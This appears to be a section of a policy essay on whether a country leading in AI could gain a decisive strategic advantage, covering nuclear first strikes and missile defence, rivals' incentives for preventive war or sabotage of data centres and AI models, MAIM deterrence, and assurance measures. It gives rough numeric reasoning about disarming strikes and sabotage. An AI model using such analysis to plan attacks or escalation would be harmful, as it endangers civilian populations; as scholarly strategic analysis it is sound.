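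But the cost wouldn't stay fixed. Decoys are usually much cheaper than interceptors. If the defender has to fire two interceptors at each incoming object, and each interceptor costs ten times as much as a decoy, it has to spend 20 times as much as the attacker to keep up. If both sides spent the same share of output, the United States, with an economy 15 times the size of Russia's, couldn't keep up, but a leader with 99 times its rivals' combined output easily could.

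A country with a missile shield might still lose some cities. A shield that stopped 99% of 1,500 incoming warheads would let 15 through. A first strike and a shield are more dangerous together. If the strike destroyed 99% of the 1,500 warheads and the shield had a 90% chance of stopping each of the remaining 15, the chance that none got through would be about 21%. A rival could also avoid the shield. Russia is developing a nuclear-armed underwater drone, and Winter-Levy mentioned weapons hidden in the target country in advance.

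Command systems are the most uncertain part of the assessment. An AI-assisted cyberattack might delay the order to retaliate while the attacker looked for the remaining weapons. Nuclear powers prepare for this with separate networks, airborne command posts and deeply buried bunkers. They also plan for losing contact. British submarines carry sealed instructions from the prime minister to follow if Britain has been destroyed. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built a system meant to ensure retaliation even if its leaders were dead.

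An attacker couldn't rehearse any of this against the real target. Lalwani doubted that a president would trust an AI system to locate every Chinese nuclear weapon, let alone risk the country's cities on it. A commenter on Kokotajlo's 2019 essay similarly predicted that several actors might have a decisive advantage at different times without acting on it, because none could be certain.

Some strategists think an attacker might not need to be certain of destroying all of a rival's nuclear weapons. Winter-Levy described a long-running dispute over whether it is worth reducing the damage a rival could do without eliminating it. Many academics think it pointless to destroy 90% of Russia's or China's weapons, since the other 10% would still be catastrophic. American policy has long assumed that losing two cities is very different from losing 20. A smaller expected loss makes the leader's threats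 more believable, so its power over a nuclear rival could grow well before it could disarm that rival.

### Whether the defender can keep up

Davidson's reply is plausible for the extreme case. It would be surprising if submarines like today's could hide from a country with 99% of world output and technology many decades ahead of its rivals'. But the reply depends on the technological lead as well as the output. A leader that grew mainly by building more of the same factories, or whose discoveries quickly reached its rivals, could outspend them on missile defence but would have no special means of finding their submarines.

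It also assumes that the followers can't adapt in time. Winter-Levy and Lalwani think the outcome depends on whether the leader's military technology improves faster than its rivals can protect their weapons. They expect deterrence to survive gradual progress, but with an arms race and a higher risk of accidents, as governments move weapons around more and give junior commanders more authority to launch. They are much less sure that deterrence would survive a jump from human-level to superhuman AI within weeks or months. Even then, they expect the leader's military to need time to test and adopt the AI's inventions.

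Followers wouldn't need large economies to make the attempt. Britain produces about 3% of world output and keeps a missile submarine at sea at all times, and North Korea has built an arsenal of perhaps 50 warheads with a far smaller economy. A follower whose economy stayed the same size could keep such forces even as its share of world output fell below 1%, but it might lack the knowledge to tell whether those forces were still safe.

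How much warning a follower got would depend on how the leader gained its advantage. Rivals would notice a country filling the oceans with sensors or building interceptors by the million, but they might not notice that its AI had become much better at interpreting satellite images and intercepted signals it already collected. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* adds that governments' beliefs about technological progress affect the nuclear risks they take, so a follower might give machines a larger role in its nuclear forces because it feared a breakthrough that hadn't happened.

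## Intervention by rivals before the lead is decisive

A government that expects to become defenceless can attack the leading country, or sabotage its economy, while it still has a chance of success. Davidson's essay sets this possibility aside.

War between well-informed governments is hard to explain because it destroys things they could have divided between them. James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) offers two main explanations. The two sides may misjudge each other, since both have reasons to bluff. Or they may know of a bargain that both prefer to fighting but cannot trust each other to keep, which political scientists call a commitment problem.

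### Why the leader's promises may not help

A rising country has good reason to promise that it will be generous later, since a war now could ruin its prospects. But the declining country knows that no court or police force can enforce that promise once the rising country is much stronger. Fearon stresses that the declining country may fight even if it expects no attack, because it expects a bad deal in peacetime. His example is the 1991 war over Kuwait. Iraq would never have invaded the United States, but controlling much more oil would have given it a lot of bargaining power.

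Suppose two countries divide a prize worth 1 a year, and both value next year's income at 90% of this year's. The stream is then worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …, or 10. The rival has a 50% chance of winning a war, the winner keeps the prize forever, and war costs each side 0.1 a year. War is therefore worth (0.5 − 0.1) × 10 = 4 to the rival.

If there is no war, the leader becomes dominant next year and the rival gets nothing from then on. The most the leader can offer is the whole of this year's prize, which is worth 1. War is worth 4 to each country, so the rival fights. Both would do better if the rival received 45% of the prize every year, which would be worth 4.5 to the rival and 5.5 to the leader. But the rival has no reason to believe that the leader would keep sharing the prize.

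If war costs 0.45 a year, war is worth only 0.5 to the rival, so the rival accepts the leader's offer and its own decline. The rival is indifferent between war and the offer when war costs 0.4 a year.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, derives the general condition. In this example, a rival with a chance p of winning, yearly war costs c and a discount factor δ fights if

(p − c) / (1 − δ) > 1 + δV,

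where V is the value, next year, of everything the leader can credibly promise from then on. With war costs of 0.1, the leader can keep the peace if V is at least 3.33, or a third of the prize every year.

### Nuclear costs, doubt and slower growth

The risk of nuclear war makes an attack much less attractive. Suppose an attack is worth 4 to the rival if it stays limited and −50 if it leads to nuclear war. The rival will attack only if it puts the chance of nuclear war below about 5.6%. This would rule out most open attacks on a nuclear power, but perhaps not a cyberattack that the leader might never trace.

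A rival that expected something worse than poverty would take greater risks. If it valued life under the leader's domination at −20 instead of zero, it would attack even with a 38% chance of nuclear war. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) calls a dominant country's threat to another's survival "trampling" and warns that a government might risk nuclear war to prevent it.

Nuclear weapons can also make the leader's promises unnecessary. A rival that expects to keep its second-strike capability knows it can hold on to its territory and independence, so V isn't zero. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Fearon argues that AGI won't overcome well-prepared nuclear forces, so governments have less reason to take extreme measures to stop a rival from getting it first.

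Doubt about the shift has a similar effect. Suppose the rival expects to keep half of the prize if the leader fails to become dominant. It then fights only if it thinks the leader's chance of dominance is above one in three. According to Patell and Guest, a rival might doubt that AI can bring a decisive strategic advantage at all, that the United States is on course to get one, or that it would use the advantage to trample anyone. If the rival thought each of these 60% likely, given the ones before it, it would put the chance of all three at about 22%, so it would wait.

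The speed of the shift matters most in Powell's analysis. If the rival's chance of winning falls to p′ next year instead of to zero, the leader would still have to pay for a war, so it can credibly leave the rival a share worth 10(p′ + 0.1). The rival now fights only if p′ is below about 23%, a drop of more than about 27 percentage points in one year. If its chance of winning fell by five points a year, that chance would reach zero after ten years without the rival ever having had a good enough reason to fight.

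Even accelerating growth might not shift power suddenly enough to provoke a war. In the earlier example of two economies that start at 60 and 40, the smaller one's share of their combined output never falls by more than about ten percentage points in a year, because it is already small when the larger economy takes off. If a country's chance of winning a war equalled its share of output, the smaller country would accept its decline. A breakthrough that suddenly exposed its nuclear forces would be far more dangerous than years of faster growth.

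This calculation assumes that both governments know the odds and that the leader makes the necessary concessions. But better information doesn't always prevent war. Powell points out that Britain became more willing to fight in 1939 as it learned more about Hitler's aims, because it found them unacceptable.

### What happened in earlier power shifts

The political scientist A. F. K. Organski argued in 1958 that war is most likely when a dissatisfied challenger catches up with the dominant power. He and Jacek Kugler tested this "power transition theory" in *The War Ledger* (1980), using the strongest states between 1860 and 1975. War broke out in half of the cases in which one contender was overtaking another and in none of the others. In *Destined for War* (2017), Graham Allison counted 16 cases over 500 years, 12 of which ended in war.

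Critics object that such counts depend heavily on which cases the researcher includes. There are also few independent cases, since one world war can be counted as several pairs of enemies. The theories also disagree about who attacks, with Organski expecting the challenger to start the war and Fearon's and Powell's models predicting that the declining power will.

The First World War only partly fits the declining-power account. German leaders feared the growth of Russian military power, and Fearon thinks this made them more willing to risk a general war in 1914. But they seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down, so he doesn't think fear of decline alone caused the war.

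Britain let the United States overtake it without fighting. By Maddison's estimates, the American economy became larger than Britain's in the 1870s. Britain accepted American demands for arbitration over Venezuela's border in the 1890s, and in 1901 it gave up its claim to share control of a Central American canal. The two countries had fairly similar political systems, an ocean separated them, and Britain was more worried about Germany. The shift also took decades, and the United States didn't threaten Britain's survival. An AI-driven shift might have none of these advantages.

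Dale Copeland argues in *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015) that trade can discourage war, but only while countries expect it to continue. A country that depends on imports has a strong reason to keep the peace if it expects to go on buying them, and a reason to fight if it expects its suppliers to cut it off. Japan bought most of its oil from the United States until an American asset freeze stopped the trade in the summer of 1941. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor that December, although many of its leaders doubted they could win a long war. If the leader in AI stopped selling it to a country that had come to depend on it, that country could become desperate in the same way.

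Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro examined hidden shifts in power in *Known Unknowns* (2014). A country that can see its rival starting a weapons programme can threaten to attack, and the rival may give up the programme. If the programme is hidden, the country may attack on suspicion. The American-led invasion of Iraq in 2003 was a preventive war against weapons programmes that no longer existed. On this reasoning, secret AI research could be more dangerous than the visible growth of factories and power stations.

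### What rivals could do

| Response | How it could help the rival | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Embargo | It slows a leader that still needs foreign machines or materials | Other countries keep selling, and the rival loses trade too |
| Sabotage | It delays the leader without open war | The leader repairs the damage or retaliates |
| Military attack | It destroys data centres, chip plants or power stations | It leads to nuclear war |
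| Counter-alliance | It gives the other countries a larger joint economy | Members make separate deals with the leader |
| Negotiated share | It avoids the cost of a conflict | The leader stops paying once it is dominant |

These responses can also work against one another. An embargo makes the leader depend less on its rivals over time, so the rivals have less to bargain with later. A counter-alliance is the least provocative way to resist and could improve the terms of a negotiated share. But its members would have to start trading and sharing technology before the leader pulled far ahead.

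Sabotage has the most precedents. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) mentions Allied operations against Nazi Germany's nuclear programme and cyberattacks on those of Iran and North Korea. It describes how sabotage could escalate from cyberattacks and tampering with AI models to the destruction of data centres or chip supply chains. The best-known cyberattack, Stuxnet, destroyed roughly 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2009 and 2010, but Iran replaced them and continued enriching uranium.

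Like an export restriction, sabotage achieves more when growth is fast. Suppose it stops the leader's growth for six months while its rivals keep growing. The leader's economy then shrinks relative to theirs by 29% if economies double every year and by 75% if they double every three months. The leader also gains more from delaying its rivals when growth is fast, so both sides would be more tempted to sabotage each other. Sytsma's simulations also favoured early action against a leader with self-reinforcing AI progress.

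### Deterrence through threatened sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) try to turn this temptation into a source of stability. They propose a system called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), analogous to Cold War mutual assured destruction. A state that makes an aggressive bid for sole control of superintelligent AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project. That expectation may deter it from trying.

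Deterrence doesn't require rivals to trust the leader, because they can still stop it. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply to critics that no superpower would remain passive while another turned a lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage. On this view, governments will threaten sabotage anyway, so they should agree on measures that make the threats less dangerous.

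Detection is one of the main difficulties. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that states can't observe one another's progress as reliably as MAIM requires. Satellites can detect a large data centre but not a better algorithm running inside it. A government could therefore miss the decisive advance or attack a project that was no threat.

Governments would also have to decide how much progress justifies an attack. Karl Mueller, in his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, notes that an explicit red line lets an opponent safely go right up to it. A vaguer threat might keep the opponent further away, but neither side would know exactly what would start a conflict. Threats of retaliation would do little to deter an attacker that hopes to remain anonymous, though Mueller adds that attacks small enough to hide will often be too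 small to achieve much.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) predicts that deterrence will be temporary, because better hardware and algorithms will keep making advanced AI easier to build. If the rivals haven't reassured each other before deterrence ends, they could end up fighting. The paper acknowledges that an unrestrained race also raises the risk of escalation, and that deterrence could provide more time to solve technical safety problems.

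RAND has published an alternative called AGI Rideout, in which a country protects its AI industry and prepares its defences so that it can survive a rival's advances without attacking. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* also favours restraint, assurance and resilience over threats of preventive war. These proposals are hard to combine with MAIM, which works only if AI projects remain vulnerable. A country that spread out its data centres and hardened them against attack would be safer from sabotage, but its rivals would be less able to stop it from seeking dominance.

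### Why growth offers no clear trigger

MAIM is meant for an AI project with a recognisable goal and a limited number of important sites, and a growing economy has neither. In the 60–40 example, the leader's share rises from 60% to 69% over the first ten years, or less than one percentage point a year. A government that wanted to go to war in the tenth year would have to explain why it couldn't tolerate 69% when it had tolerated 68%.

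Most of the growth would take place in civilian factories, power stations and mines. The United Nations Charter allows countries to defend themselves against an armed attack, but not to attack another country because it is growing richer. A rival's companies and consumers might also be buying the leader's cheap robots and medicines, and would lose from a conflict.

War becomes less promising for a rival the longer it waits for clearer evidence. In the example, the smaller economy's share falls to 14% by year 15 and below 10% within another eight months. If its chance of winning equaled its share and its losses from war were 0.1 a year, fighting would no longer be worth anything by then.

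Some governments might not want to stop the leader. Mueller suggests that China could let the United States develop AGI first, copy the results and try to make better use of them. Sabotage would then be counterproductive, and spying would be a priority. Chinese leaders might also doubt that the American government could control an AGI that a private company had built.

The leader could give rivals a reason to intervene by trying to protect its lead, for example through a sudden ban on AI exports, a huge programme of missile interceptors or an attempt to seize most of the resources in space. A leader that wanted to avoid intervention would therefore do better to keep trading and move slowly, but that would give its technology more time to spread.

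### When the leader might attack

A leader that is still pulling ahead has little reason to start a war, because it will be stronger if it waits. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, note that Fearon's and Powell's models predict this for rising states in general, but that Germany and Japan were both rising when they went to war in the Second World War.

The leader's incentives change if it expects others to catch up. Suppose it has a 90% chance of winning a war today, but this will fall to 50% next year when its rival gets equally good AI. If war costs 0.1 a year, war is worth 8 to the leader and the most its rival can credibly offer is worth 6.4, so the leader attacks. If war costs 0.2 a year, war is worth 7 and the rival's best credible offer is worth 7.3, so the leader keeps the peace.

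Burdette and Demelash (2025) conclude in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that the probability of preventive attack is low in absolute terms, but that a country is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival's. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's two explanations for war to the period before one state develops superintelligence. It concludes, more pessimistically, that the risk of war is significant, mainly because of the commitment problem.

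The nuclear precedents support Burdette and Demelash's low estimate. The United States didn't attack the Soviet Union to protect its nuclear monopoly in the 1940s. It considered acting against China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s but didn't, and China tested a bomb in 1964. However, a leader with far better AI could have easier options than bombing. Kokotajlo expects such a leader to look for weapons or political schemes that would slow its rivals for a few months, which might be long enough.

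### Making restraint believable

Patell and Guest examine how the United States could convince its rivals that it wouldn't trample their interests. They identify two basic difficulties. The first is that a penalty that would deter the United States today might no longer deter it once AI had made it far richer and stronger. The second is that even if the present government is sincere, a later one might not be, or power might change the intentions of the people who hold it.

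A leader's public promises of restraint are weak assurances. Breaking them would hurt its reputation, but a country that no longer needed others might not care. Spending a lot of money to show good faith wouldn't help much either, because an aggressive leader gains even more than a restrained one from avoiding a preventive war and so would be willing to spend just as much.

A more promising option is for the leader to put assets in escrow, handing them to someone who returns them only if the leader keeps its word. In the worked example, a dominant leader would gain 3.33, or more than three years of the entire prize, by taking back the third it had promised its rival. The assets would have to be worth more than that, keep their value in a much larger economy, and stay beyond the leader's reach.

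Patell and Guest also consider AI systems that refuse to help violate another country's sovereignty. Developers can't yet make models refuse reliably, and foreign governments would find it very hard to rule out secret systems without the restriction. Refusals also wouldn't prevent the leader from gaining an advantage through economic growth. An AI that refused to design weapons could still design better factories and robots, which the leader could later use to make weapons.

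Assurances don't have to be perfect to prevent a war. Rivals that are unsure about the danger may need only a little reassurance to hold back. If they expect to catch up eventually, the assurances need to last only until then.

### Sharing the gains

With fast growth, even a small share of the future prize could be a generous settlement for the rival. Suppose that, starting next year, peace would raise the prize from 1 to 100 a year, and that a war would prevent this, whoever won. War is still worth 4 to the rival, so a credible promise of about a third of 1% of the new prize would keep the peace. But if the winner of a war could take over the growing economy, and the costs of war rose in proportion, the rival would need about 40%.

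The form of the payment matters as well as its size. Fearon notes that a rising state can make itself safer by transferring some of the sources of its new strength, as European powers did by letting rivals make compensating territorial gains. In an AI boom, this could mean letting a rival own chips, power stations and robot factories on its own soil. The leader could cancel a yearly payment at any time, but it would have to use force to take back the factories. But a leader that wants to outgrow the world would then be letting its rivals own the assets they need to keep up.

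Mueller suggests that rewards work best when they are continuous and depend on good behaviour. He mentions joint AI development and technology exchanges between American and Chinese companies, but doubts that either country could easily reassure the other now. Sharing technology could also improve the recipient's ability to attack.

### Talks between the United States and China

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans raised concerns about China's misuse of AI, while the Chinese objected to American restrictions on their AI industry. The meeting ended without a joint agreement.

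In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Their understanding didn't cover other military uses of AI or its effects on economic power.

A binding limit on AI development would be much harder to negotiate. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that civilian and military AI are so similar that inspectors would need access to a country's economic and military secrets. They propose that leading states and companies instead agree on standards that make military systems recognisable. Such standards might reduce fear of a hidden weapon, but they wouldn't limit civilian growth.

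A channel for reporting AI incidents would be a more modest step. If a major data centre failed, the host government could use the channel to ask whether the other side was responsible before retaliating. It would still need its own evidence, since a saboteur would have strong reason to deny the attack.
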